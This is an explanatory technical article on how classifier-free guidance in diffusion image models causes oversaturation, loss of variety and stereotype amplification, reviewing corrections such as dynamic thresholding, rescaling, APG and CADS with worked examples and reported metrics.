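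Their alternative, dynamic thresholding, shrinks the whole prediction. At each step, the sampler sets s to a high percentile of the absolute values of all the predicted pixels. The example pictures in the paper use the 99.5th percentile. If s is above 1, the sampler clips the prediction to the range from −s to s and divides everything by s. With s = 2, the two pixels come out as follows.

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Difference |
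|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with the prompt, no guidance | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Guided, w = 7.5 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Guided, then clipped | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Guided, then dynamic thresholding | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

Clipping leaves almost no contrast between the two pixels. Dynamic thresholding keeps their ratio, and the contrast is still a little stronger than without guidance. Setting the threshold at a percentile instead of the maximum stops a few extreme values from darkening the whole picture. In a 64 × 64 colour image, the sampler clips the top 0.5%, or about 61 of the 12,288 values.

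On Imagen's trade-off curves, dynamic thresholding gave higher CLIP scores than clipping at similar or better FID. The paper gives no figures for the gain, so its size is hard to state. Because dynamic thresholding moved the whole curve, a guidance scale chosen with clipping may no longer be the best one.

Neither method can be applied directly to Stable Diffusion. The values in its compressed images, called latents, have no fixed maximum that represents white, so they have no natural clipping point. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) also reports that dynamic thresholding tends to produce images that lack detail.

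### Later accounts of the cause

Latent models also oversaturate, so Imagen's fixed pixel range can't be the whole explanation. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the norm of the latent (its length as a vector) in Stable Diffusion 3.5 increased with the guidance scale, and that larger norms went with more saturated images.

They also proved a related result for a simplified case in which each class of images forms a round cluster. For a class on the outer edge of the collection, guided sampling always ends further out than unguided sampling from the same starting noise. The unconditional prediction covers all the classes, so it lies closer to the middle than the conditional one, and guidance moves the sample away from it and therefore outwards.

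Sadat and colleagues show the same drift in a numerical example. They used two clusters in 500 dimensions, for which a program can calculate the ideal prediction exactly, without a neural network. At a high guidance scale, the samples still drifted away from the true centre of their cluster.

In both of these results, the predictions are perfect, so no network can fail on unfamiliar input, yet the samples still overshoot. The extrapolation alone is therefore enough to cause overshoot. The mismatch between training and sampling in Imagen's account could make the overshoot worse, and may well explain the blank and diverging images, but it isn't needed to explain strong colours. However, real images don't form round clusters, and the link between norm and saturation is a correlation in one model.

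In *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, Song and Lai (2025) found that images were still oversaturated when they removed the fine detail from both predictions before applying guidance. This is expected, because the colour of a large area is coarse information. They proposed that oversaturation builds up in regions where the coarse signal barely changes between steps. Small changes from guidance add up in these regions because they go in the same direction, while in other regions they partly cancel out. Removing the coarse signal from the static regions reduced the oversaturation in their example images.

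Their own measurements make this second claim doubtful. On Stable Diffusion 3 at w = 10, ordinary guidance gave a mean saturation of 0.44. Weakening the coarse signal only in the most static regions left it at 0.44, and it fell to 0.37 only when they weakened the signal over most of the image. The strength of the correction seems to have changed along with the area, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of area, but it provides no evidence that the static regions play a special role.

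Backour and colleagues' work suggests why some amplification is useful in the first place. When an image is noisy, the best prediction is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind it, and averages vary less than the things averaged:

variance of predictions = variance of real images − average remaining uncertainty

If a pixel has mean 0 and variance 1 across real images, and the noise also has variance 1, the best prediction of the pixel is half its noisy value. That prediction has a variance of only 0.5. Backour and colleagues argue that guidance restores the missing variance. If so, images would become oversaturated when guidance restores too much. Backour and colleagues didn't measure saturation, so this link to oversaturation is an inference, but it fits the overshoot that Jin and colleagues and Sadat and colleagues found.

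### Rescaling the guided prediction

*Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin et al., 2023) reports that at the strongest noise level used to train Stable Diffusion, each input still contained about 7% of the original image's amplitude, enough to reveal its average brightness. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is zero, so the model kept producing images of medium brightness. After the noise schedule was changed to remove the remaining signal, strong guidance overexposed the images. Imagen's schedule also removes nearly all of the image. Oversaturation therefore seems to depend on the noise schedule as well as on w.

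Their correction brings the spread of the guided prediction back towards that of the conditional one:

rescaled = guided × (standard deviation of conditional / standard deviation of guided)

final = φ × rescaled + (1 − φ) × guided

The standard deviation is calculated over all the values in one image's prediction, and φ sets the strength of the correction. At φ = 1, Lin and colleagues found the images "overly plain". A possible reason, based on Backour and colleagues' variance argument, is that the conditional prediction itself varies less than a real image. Lin and colleagues found that φ values between 0.5 and 0.75 looked best, and they recommend 0.7 at w = 7.5.

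Guidance raises the standard deviation of the two example pixels from 0.20 to 0.525. With φ = 0.7, the formula multiplies both guided values by 0.57, which gives 1.13 and 0.54. Like dynamic thresholding, it shrinks the whole prediction by a single factor, so it reduces useful and harmful changes equally.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with and without their changes, which improved FID at w = 7.5 from 22.96 to 21.66. Those changes included a new noise schedule, a new training target and a different choice of sampling steps as well as the rescaling, so the figures don't show how much the rescaling contributed.

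### Adaptive projected guidance

Sadat and colleagues developed a more selective correction, adaptive projected guidance (APG). They write ordinary guidance as a step away from the conditional prediction:

guided = x + (w − 1) × d

Here x is the conditional prediction of the finished image, and d is the conditional minus the unconditional prediction. They treat both as long vectors and split d into a part parallel to x and a part at right angles to it:

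parallel part = ((d · x) / (x · x)) × x

orthogonal part = d − parallel part

The parallel part is a multiple of the predicted image itself. If the multiple is positive, adding it works like turning up the contrast, since every value moves further from zero by the same factor. The orthogonal part changes the image in other ways. APG weakens the parallel part:

corrected d = orthogonal part + η × parallel part

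With η = 1 this is ordinary guidance. Sadat and colleagues recommend η = 0, which removes the parallel part entirely.

In the two-pixel example, x is (0.7, 0.3) and d is (0.2, 0.1). The parallel part is about (0.205, 0.088), so nearly all the difference is extra contrast. At w = 7.5, it would multiply the conditional prediction by 2.9. The orthogonal part is about (−0.005, 0.012), and adding 6.5 times that to x gives (0.67, 0.38), which is well within range without clipping. Two pixels allow little orthogonal change, but a real image has thousands of values, so guidance can change its content a great deal without a parallel part.

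The projection has to use the predicted image. When Sadat and colleagues projected onto the predicted noise instead, the pictures looked almost the same as with ordinary guidance, probably because a vector parallel to the noise is only weakly related to the image's contrast.

APG also shortens d whenever its length exceeds a limit r, and subtracts a share of the previous steps' differences (reverse momentum) so that guidance doesn't keep pushing in the same direction. The extra computing time is about 0.45 milliseconds per step for Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 130 milliseconds for a pass through the network.

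Each cell in the table gives the figure for ordinary guidance first, then the figure for APG at the same nominal scale. EDM2-S and DiT-XL/2 are ImageNet models, and the two versions of Stable Diffusion used COCO captions.

| Model and scale | Saturation | Contrast | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, w = 4 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 |
| DiT-XL/2, w = 4 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 |
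| Stable Diffusion 2.1, w = 10 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, w = 15 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.17 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 |

Sadat and colleagues attribute the drop in saturation mainly to the projection, but their results for EDM2-S are less clear. Without the projection, the other two components still lowered saturation from 0.46 to 0.37. Adding the projection lowered it to 0.33. Removing either of the other components from this full set raised saturation by at most 0.01. The components' effects evidently overlap, so each component's measured contribution depends on the order in which they are added.

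Some of the FID gains may come from weaker guidance. FID is usually best at low guidance scales, and shortening or trimming the guidance step may partly have the same effect as lowering the scale. For DiT-XL/2, oversaturation decreased and precision fell from 0.92 to 0.89, and a lower scale would also reduce both. For EDM2-S, precision stayed at 0.85 while recall rose by 0.14, which is harder to explain by weaker guidance alone.

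A fairer comparison lets each method use its own best scale. Jin and colleagues ran ordinary guidance and APG on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with only 10 sampling steps, while testing a competing correction. Their best FID was 16.6 for ordinary guidance and 16.1 for APG, and their best CLIP scores were 0.318 and 0.319. At w = 15 the FID gap was much larger, at 20.3 for ordinary guidance and 16.1 for APG. In this test, APG mainly reduced the damage from a high scale and improved the results only slightly at a well-chosen one.

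Other researchers have combined the projection with different kinds of guidance. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) adds it to a method that splits the guidance into coarse and fine detail, and shows that this makes colours more realistic. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) applies it to autoguidance, which replaces the unconditional prediction with that of a weaker model. Together with one other change, this improved FID on ImageNet from 1.80 to 1.49.

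### Why CLIP score gives no warning

CLIP learned to match images with captions. A caption such as "a red bus next to a building" doesn't specify how red the bus should be, so an image of an oversaturated bus is still closer to that caption than to one about a dog. Strong colour may even make the match easier to recognise. The CLIP score doesn't compare the image with real photographs, so it doesn't measure whether the colours are natural.

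Song and Lai measured the result for ordinary guidance, generating 10,000 images per setting from COCO captions. Each cell gives the figure for w = 5, then the figure for w = 15.

| Model | Saturation | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.32 → 0.39 | 16.75 → 16.63 | 37.45 → 39.85 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.31 → 0.39 | 17.13 → 17.38 | 91.35 → 112.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 16.48 → 17.55 | 37.56 → 59.30 |
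| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 16.52 → 17.04 | 32.80 → 45.35 |

Saturation rose and FID worsened in all four models, yet CLIP score improved in three of them. These CLIP scores are about half of what other researchers get on a 0–100 scale, and the FIDs are unusually high, so only comparisons within the table are reliable. In *Classifier-free Guidance with Adaptive Scaling*, Malarz, Kasymov and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Between w = 7.5 and w = 12.5, CLIP score rose only from 0.319 to 0.320, while FID worsened from 18.98 to 22.32.

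Raising the scale changes an image's content as well as its colours, so better prompt alignment could mask a penalty for saturation. Comparing corrected and uncorrected images at the same scale comes closer to isolating the effect of colour. At w = 10, Song and Lai's correction lowered saturation by 0.03 to 0.08 in the four models, and CLIP score changed by no more than 0.03 points. At w = 15, the correction improved FID in every model, by 18 points in Stable Diffusion XL, but it also lowered every model's CLIP score, so a developer going by CLIP score would have rejected it. Sadat and colleagues report a CLIP score of 0.31 for Stable Diffusion both with ordinary guidance and with APG.

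CLIP score does fall when the damage is severe enough. In Jin and colleagues' test with 10 steps, it dropped from 0.318 at w = 4 to 0.290 at w = 15 with ordinary guidance. With so few steps, each one moves the image a long way towards an overshooting prediction, so the distortion probably destroys some of the content. Imagen's curves suggest something similar, since CLIP score was lower with clipping, which wipes out detail. In a sweep with a normal number of steps, the fall would start at far too high a guidance scale to be useful. In Backour and colleagues' sweep of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CLIP score didn't peak until the scale reached 11.5. Human preference models aren't a reliable substitute, because several of them give saturated images higher scores and, according to *Guidance Matters* (2026), score APG below ordinary guidance.

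None of these experiments changed colour alone, but a developer can do so by taking finished images from one moderate guidance scale, making copies in an image editor with saturation or contrast multiplied by, say, 0.8, 1.25 and 1.5, and computing a CLIP score for each copy. The content and prompts stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the edit. If the score barely changes, or rises with saturation, the developer can't rely on that CLIP model's score to guard against oversaturation.

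### Adding colour to a sweep

Sadat and colleagues' two colour measures are easy to add to a guidance sweep. The saturation of a pixel is its value in the HSV colour system, which depends on the largest and smallest of its red, green and blue values:

saturation = (largest − smallest) / largest

Saturation runs from 0 for a grey pixel to 1 for a pure red one. The program averages it over each image and then over all the images at one guidance scale. To measure contrast, the program converts each image to greyscale, takes the standard deviation of the pixel values, and averages that over the images.

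Generated images should come close to real ones on both measures, so the developer then computes the same two numbers for real images. With COCO prompts, these are the photographs that belong to the captions, resized in the same way as for FID. A set of black-and-white pictures would have a saturation of 0, the best possible score in Sadat and colleagues' tables, which mark lower saturation as better. Without a value for real images, the developer can't tell whether the 0.18 that APG gave for Stable Diffusion XL is natural or too pale.

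Averages can also match by accident, for example when half the images are garish and the other half washed out, so it helps to plot the whole distribution of pixel values. Sadat and colleagues did this for 100 images from each method and 100 real ImageNet pictures. Ordinary guidance produced spikes at the extreme values, and APG's distribution was closer to the real one. A simple way to measure these spikes is to record the share of pixel values at the minimum or maximum. This also helps guard against a weakness of HSV saturation, which can be high for pixels that look almost black. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 20, 5 and 5 out of 255, for example, has a saturation of 0.75.

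About 1,000 images should be enough for the check. If saturation had a standard deviation of 0.15 across images, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.005, which is small compared with the increases of 0.07 to 0.14 in Song and Lai's sweep. The unguided images at w = 1 are a useful second reference. If they are already more saturated than the photographs, the cause lies in the model or its training data, and lowering the scale may not fix it. For paintings or advertising, the developer needs reference images in the intended style instead of COCO photographs.

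If saturation or contrast rises well above the reference within the range of scales being considered, the developer can choose a scale below that point or turn on a correction. Turning on a correction requires a new sweep, because the old optimum no longer applies. Among the five scales in Jin and colleagues' main comparison, ordinary guidance had its best FID at w = 4, while FID with APG was still improving at w = 15.

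## Loss of variety among images of one prompt

High guidance scales also make the images for one prompt look alike. This fault is not visible in any single image, so it is easier to miss than strong colour. Someone who asks four times for a dog on a beach might get four good pictures of the same golden retriever, facing the same way.

CLIP score can't measure repetition among images of one prompt because it is computed separately for each image. FID can reflect this repetition, but only weakly in the usual COCO sweep, which generates one image per caption and pools them all.

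### How pooling hides repetition

The variance of a pooled set has two parts:

variance of all images = variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt

Suppose one feature has a variance of 1 across real photographs, with 0.8 coming from differences between captions and 0.2 from differences among photographs that fit the same caption. A model that always drew the average picture for each caption would lose all of the 0.2. The pooled standard deviation would fall only from 1 to 0.894, which would add (1 − 0.894)² = 0.011 to the one-feature version of FID. A shift of 0.11 in the mean would add about the same amount.

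Recall can also be high when images of one prompt vary little. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil et al., 2024) measured recall on 30,000 COCO captions with one image each, and variety within a prompt on 5,000 captions with ten images each. One of the models it tested, PerCo, is a compression model that receives a compressed copy of a photograph along with its caption. Among the models that take an image as input, PerCo had the highest recall and the lowest variety within a prompt. It rebuilds each photograph faithfully, so its pooled output covers the real photographs well, but ten reconstructions of one photograph are nearly identical.

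### A worked example with two bell curves

The sharpened density, p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w), gives a first idea of why guidance causes repetition. Let x be a single feature, such as how much of the frame the dog fills. Images in general follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and images for the prompt follow one with mean 1 and variance 1. Multiplying the powers gives another bell curve, with

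variance = 4/(3w + 1)

mean = 4w/(3w + 1)

The variance drops from 1 to 0.4 at w = 3 and to 0.17 at w = 7.5. The mean moves from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.28, away from images in general. So the images cluster more tightly, around a slightly exaggerated version of the typical image for the prompt.

Bradley and Nakkiran used two curves with the same mean to show that samplers don't produce this density. Solving the sampler equations for this example by their method gives the following results.

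| Guidance scale w | Sharpened density: mean, variance | DDPM: mean, variance | DDIM: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.20, 0.40 | 1.31, 0.27 | 1.50, 0.06 |
| 7.5 | 1.28, 0.17 | 1.33, 0.10 | 1.44, 0.0001 |

The samplers again narrow the spread more than the formula does, and here they also move the mean further.

The narrowing depends on images of the prompt having less spread than images in general. If both curves had a variance of 1, guidance would move the mean but leave the variance at 1 for every w, and if the curves were identical, it would change nothing. Guidance therefore removes variety mainly in features that the prompt makes more predictable without fully determining them. The word "vase" doesn't specify a camera angle, but most photographs of vases are probably taken from the side, and guidance strengthens that tendency.

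Guidance suppresses rare versions of a subject most. Bradley and Nakkiran built an example in which the images for a prompt form 12 clusters. One cluster holds 48% of the images and the others hold about 5% each, while images in general are spread almost evenly. At w = 3, the sharpened density cubes these shares, so a ratio of 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1 and the largest cluster ends up with 99%. When they ran the DDPM sampler at this scale, its output also concentrated around the largest cluster.

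Some of the variety that guidance removes in this example was error. Bradley and Nakkiran also trained a small network on the 12 clusters, and without guidance it scattered samples into regions where there should have been hardly any. The network had learned the area around the large cluster best, so guidance moved the samples to where the network's predictions were accurate. Guidance can therefore improve images both by favouring typical ones and by avoiding the network's mistakes, and measuring variety alone doesn't show which has happened.

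### What later theory puts in place of the sharpened density

Jiang and Ma's exact formula for deterministic samplers can also be written as the unguided density multiplied by a factor that builds up along the path from noise to image. Each moment contributes to this factor in proportion to w − 1 and to the rate at which noise enters at that moment. In standard models that rate varies about a hundredfold and is highest when the image is still mostly noise, so a constant guidance scale has most of its effect early. The early steps settle the image's layout, which may be why guided images often share a composition and differ only in detail.

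Backour and colleagues instead attribute the loss of variety to the networks' errors. The same pair of predictions, with and without the prompt, guides every image, and similar noisy inputs produce similar errors in those predictions. Guidance amplifies the errors, so it pushes neighbouring paths in the same direction and they all arrive at the same kind of image.

They illustrated this with points drawn from ten clusters. They started with an idealised sampler that adds random noise of exactly the right size and shape at each step, then replaced the independent noise with a fixed pattern that moved similar points in similar ways. As they made the pattern smoother, the samples gathered in fewer clusters but stayed within real ones. Raising the guidance scale with a pair of trained networks had the same effect. The match is visual and the example has only two dimensions, so it shows that shared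 errors could cause the loss of variety, but not how much they contribute in a text-to-image model.

Measurements don't support the bell-curve example's prediction that DDIM leaves far less variety than DDPM at the same scale. In *CADS*, Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023) measured recall with several samplers. On ImageNet at w = 5, recall was 0.32 with DDPM and 0.35 with DDIM. For Stable Diffusion at w = 9, it was 0.25 with DDPM and 0.29 with DPM++, another deterministic sampler. Recall was slightly higher with the deterministic sampler in both cases. Bradley and Nakkiran also remark that the two kinds of sampler behave similarly in practice, and found in a small experiment that they grow more alike when the classes overlap. The theory explains why variety shrinks, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate how much will remain at a particular scale, such as w = 7.5.

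### GLIDE and DALL-E 2

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) introduces unCLIP, the OpenAI design behind DALL-E 2, and directly compares the variety of its images with that of GLIDE's. The two main parts of unCLIP are a prior, which turns the caption into a CLIP image vector, and a decoder, which turns that vector into a picture. GLIDE generates pictures without first producing an image vector. For the comparison, the researchers applied guidance to unCLIP's decoder.

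GLIDE and unCLIP each generated pictures of a green vase of red roses on a table at increasing guidance scales, with each picture's starting noise held fixed. As the scale increased, GLIDE's pictures converged on the same camera angle, colours and vase size. The lighting and shadows in unCLIP's pictures became more realistic, but the content of each picture stayed the same because its own CLIP vector had fixed that content before guidance began.

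One prompt is only an illustration, so the researchers also asked people to compare the two models. For 1,000 COCO captions, raters saw a 4 × 4 grid of images from each model and chose the more varied grid. In other comparisons, they judged photorealism and caption match. The researchers had set both models' sampling options to do well on an automatic estimate of photorealism.

| Version of unCLIP | Preferred to GLIDE for photorealism | For caption match | For variety |
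|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion prior | 48.9% | 45.3% | 70.5% |
| Autoregressive prior | 47.1% | 41.1% | 62.6% |

The margins of error are about 3 percentage points. With the better prior, unCLIP's images were about as photorealistic as GLIDE's, clearly more varied, and somewhat worse at matching the caption. unCLIP also had more trouble than GLIDE giving two objects the right colours, for example a red cube on top of a blue one.

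Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether lowering GLIDE's guidance scale would give the same variety as unCLIP. At a scale of 2.0, GLIDE came very close to unCLIP on photorealism and caption match, but raters still found its pictures less varied. Guidance seems to reduce variety less when it acts on a stage that no longer determines the content, as with Imagen's upsampler.

Guidance also worsened unCLIP's FID much less than GLIDE's. Ramesh and colleagues take this as further evidence that guidance reduces variety less in unCLIP, because FID "heavily penalizes non-diverse generations". The raters' choices support this interpretation, but the FID results alone couldn't establish it, because FID also reflects other effects of guidance.

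### Recall at higher scales and in newer models

Sadat and colleagues report that DiT, the ImageNet model, had a recall of 0.49 at w = 2.5 and 0.32 at w = 5. They scored 10,000 real ImageNet photographs in the same way and got a recall of about 0.75 and a precision of 0.75. At w = 5, DiT's precision was 0.92. Precision above that of real photographs means that the generated images stay in the densest part of the real ones, not that they are better pictures. A developer who maximises precision may therefore be selecting for less varied images.

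Backour and colleagues measured recall for three versions of Stable Diffusion, each at its published scale, with one image for each of 10,000 COCO captions.

| Model | Published scale | Recall, Inception | Recall, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.482 | 0.597 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.555 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.5 | 0.448 | 0.438 |

The oldest model has the highest recall even though it has the highest guidance scale. The small differences in the Inception column may be noise. For the Medium model, lowering the scale from 4.5 to 4.14 lowered Inception recall by 0.007 but raised DINOv2 recall by 0.015. The Large model's drop to 0.438 is too big to dismiss as noise. But the images were only 480 pixels wide, which is much further from the size the 3.5 models were built for than from the oldest model's, and this could have lowered the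 3.5 models' recall.

### Measuring variety within a prompt

To measure repetition, a developer has to generate several images for each prompt. The simplest measure converts each image into a feature vector and compares every pair:

variety = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of images for one prompt

The developer then averages this over the prompts. Astolfi and colleagues used features from DreamSim, a network whose similarities agree well with human judgement. Sadat and colleagues used SSCD, a network for detecting copied images. As with FID, results from different feature networks aren't comparable.

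The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. A program puts the similarities of all n images into an n × n table, divides it by n and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

It is 1 for n copies of one image and n for n unrelated images. The two measures can disagree, for example on four images generated from one prompt.

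| The four images | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one image | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies each of two unrelated images | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four different images, each pair with similarity 1/3 | 0.67 | 3.46 |
| Four unrelated images | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, a user gets two pictures to choose from, and in the third row, four related ones. The average distance is the same for both rows but the Vendi score differs, which makes it better for detecting near-duplicates. The average distance is easier to explain and compute.

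Unlike recall, these two measures don't need real photographs, so they can be used for watercolours or invented creatures, but they give no reference for how much variety is enough. COCO can't supply one because it has only one photograph for each caption. GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, is more suitable. Astolfi and colleagues drew 162 prompts from it, each naming an object and a region, with about 180 real photographs per prompt.

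Both measures also count defects as variety. An image of a dog with five legs is far from an image of a dog with four, so the unguided images may score best. A developer should therefore use variety only to compare scales whose images are good enough in other respects. Comparing four scales with ten images for each of 500 prompts takes 20,000 images, fewer than many sweeps generate for FID. If the images from two scales match the prompts about equally well, the scale with more variety is the better choice unless users want similar images.

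### Fronts for consistency, variety and realism

Astolfi and colleagues plotted consistency, variety and realism against each other in pairs. Consistency is how well an image matches its prompt, which they measured by using one model to generate questions about the prompt and another to answer them from the image. They measured variety with pairwise DreamSim and recall, and realism with precision and similarity to the real photograph for the same prompt.

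Each model was run at many settings, mainly different guidance scales and amounts of filtering by CLIP score. The front in each plot consists of the Pareto-efficient points.

On COCO, consistency and realism mostly rose together, and variety fell as either of them rose. Raising the guidance scale from 1.01 (almost no guidance) to 3 gave every model its largest gain in consistency. Raising it further added less consistency and, in most models, continued to reduce variety. Beyond 7.5, realism mostly stopped improving, and in most models it declined at very high scales, while consistency could still increase a little. Keeping only the images with the highest CLIP scores also raised consistency and reduced variety, but less than guidance did.

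The fronts also separate older models from newer ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached the greatest variety within a prompt, version 2.1 the highest recall, and Stable Diffusion XL the highest consistency, above 95%. Each model ran at a range of scales, and lowering the scale on Stable Diffusion XL didn't make it as varied as version 1.5, so a high default scale can't explain the difference. XL Turbo, a faster model distilled from XL that has no adjustable guidance scale, lost still more variety for little or no gain in realism. Part of the loss therefore comes from training, and changing the guidance scale can't undo it.

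The choice of features also affected this comparison. Stable Diffusion XL was far from the front for precision and recall, which used Inception features, but on the front with DreamSim features. Astolfi and colleagues suspect that Inception features are affected by the lack of fine detail in the model's smooth images.

### Adding noise to the prompt: CADS

The condition-annealed diffusion sampler (CADS), from Sadat and colleagues, regains variety without lowering the guidance scale. It blurs the prompt at the start of sampling and restores it later. At each step, the sampler replaces the vector y that represents the prompt with

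noisy prompt = √γ × y + s × √(1 − γ) × n

where n is fresh random noise, s sets its strength, and γ rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. For Stable Diffusion they used s = 0.25. For the first tenth of the process γ is 0, so the network receives no information about the prompt. Over the next three tenths γ rises steadily, and for the remaining six tenths the prompt is intact. The sampler also rescales the noisy vector to its original mean and standard deviation, which keeps the process stable.

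During the first steps, the starting noise and what images generally look like determine the layout, so different starting noise leads to different compositions. The prompt returns early enough to determine what the picture shows. The method needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time.

Sadat and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion with ten images for each of 1,000 COCO captions, and on DiT with ImageNet categories.

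| Measure | Stable Diffusion, w = 9 | With CADS | DiT, w = 5 | With CADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Vendi score | 4.80 | 6.41 | 5.07 | 7.98 |
| Average similarity | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| FID | 49.48 | 44.16 | 20.83 | 9.47 |

With CADS, the variety among ten Stable Diffusion images rose from that of about five unrelated images to that of about six and a half. CLIP score was 0.31 with and without CADS, which is encouraging, but a small loss would not show up at two decimal places. For DiT, the share of images that a classifier put in the right category fell from 98% to 96%.

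On ImageNet, lowering the guidance scale did not work as well as CADS. Ordinary sampling at w = 2.5 gave a recall of 0.49 and an FID of 12.72, both worse than CADS achieved at w = 5. Weakening the guidance early in sampling, without adding noise to the prompt, raised recall at w = 5 only from 0.32 to 0.39. There is no such comparison for Stable Diffusion, where the gains from CADS were smaller.

CADS has several settings, and their best values depend on the guidance scale. Too much noise damages the images, and too little has hardly any effect. Like the colour corrections, CADS changes which guidance scale works best. Sadat and colleagues list an FID of 2.27 for DiT at w = 1.5 with ordinary sampling, and their best FID with CADS was 1.70, at w = 2.

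### When users want sameness

Not everyone considers the loss of variety a fault. Someone who needs one clear picture of a bus for a slide may prefer a model that reliably gives the standard view, and a company making a set of icons may want them to look alike. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that guided images can look better than images drawn from the true distribution for a prompt, since training pictures from the web are often cluttered and people may prefer an isolated subject. Astolfi and colleagues value variety because they want models that represent the world, but they conclude that no model is best for every purpose.

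Users can meet part of this demand without a high guidance scale. A user who wants the same picture again can reuse the starting noise, which works at any scale, and one who wants a particular view can often ask for it in the prompt. Recovering variety by rewriting the prompt is harder, because the user has to know what is missing, and the loss can include whole groups of people and kinds of scene. But reusing the noise doesn't give a consistent look across different prompts, so the icon maker still has a reason to prefer a high scale.

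The best guidance scale can depend on how many images a user looks at before choosing one. As an invented example, suppose a user's liking for the images of a prompt follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a higher guidance scale raises the mean to 0.3 but halves the standard deviation. A user who takes the first image gains 0.3 on average from the higher scale. The best of four draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so a user who picks the best of four images does worse at the higher scale, averaging 0.3 + 0.51 = 0.81 instead of 1.03.

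## Concentration on stereotypes

When guidance makes the images for a prompt more alike, which kinds of image disappear also matters. GLIDE (filtered), the 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE that OpenAI released to the public, still produced stereotypes even though Nichol and colleagues had filtered images of people and violence out of its training data. It generated more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". For "a religious place", it tended to generate church-like buildings, and this tendency was stronger at a guidance scale of 3.0 than without guidance when starting from the same noise.

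The paper shows sample pictures of this but gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. To measure it, a developer has to count how many images show a church, or any other attribute, at several guidance scales.

### What the sharpened density predicts

The sharpened density gives a simple prediction for an attribute that an image either has or lacks. Write each share as odds, so that 70% becomes 70/30 = 2.33. Then

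odds with guidance = (odds for the prompt)^w × (odds among all images)^(1−w)

If 70% of the unguided images for a prompt show an attribute, the effect of guidance depends on how common that attribute is among images in general.

| Share among all images | Share for the prompt, w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 44% | 7% |

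In the first row, the odds among all images are 1, so at w = 3 the guided odds are 2.33³ = 12.7, or 93%. In the last row, the odds among all images are 4, so the guided odds are 12.7/16 = 0.79, or 44%, and guidance has turned the majority into a minority. On this account, guidance amplifies whatever distinguishes the prompt from the average image, which may not be what most images for the prompt show.

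The formula also applies to the ratio between any two kinds of image. If, without guidance, "a religious place" produced churches and temples in the same ratio as the whole image collection, guidance would not change that ratio. Guidance adds churches only if the phrase already produces a higher ratio of churches to temples than the collection has. That could happen if people write "religious place" under a larger share of church pictures than temple pictures.

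Treating an attribute as a single yes or no ignores differences within each group. Kim, Kim and colleagues proved in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) that the sharpened density keeps group shares constant if the factor by which the prompt makes an image more probable has the same distribution in every group. Equal averages aren't enough. Suppose half the images for a prompt show women and half show men. The prompt makes every image of a woman twice as probable. For men, it leaves half the images as probable as before and makes the other half three times as probable. The average factor is 2 for both groups, but at w = 3 guidance squares the factors, which gives averages of 4 and 5, so the share of men rises to 56%. At w = 7.5 it reaches 87%. A group can therefore gain share because some of its images fit the prompt extremely well.

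All of this is an idealised prediction, since real samplers don't produce the sharpened density.

### Datasets with a built-in bias

Many audits have found stereotypes in image generators. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites two, by Luccioni and colleagues and by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that generated pictures of occupations were more skewed by gender and ethnicity than real-world figures. Audits like these use a single default guidance scale, so they don't measure how much of the skew comes from guidance.

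Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, did vary the scale, using models trained on data with a known bias. In one dataset, nearly all faces labelled young were women's and nearly all labelled old were men's. Another contained images of two handwritten digits, with at least 90% of one digit's images on a red background and at least 90% of the other's on green. For both datasets, the share of generated images that followed the pattern rose with the guidance scale. This share could be smaller than in the training data at low scales, and it was larger at high scales.

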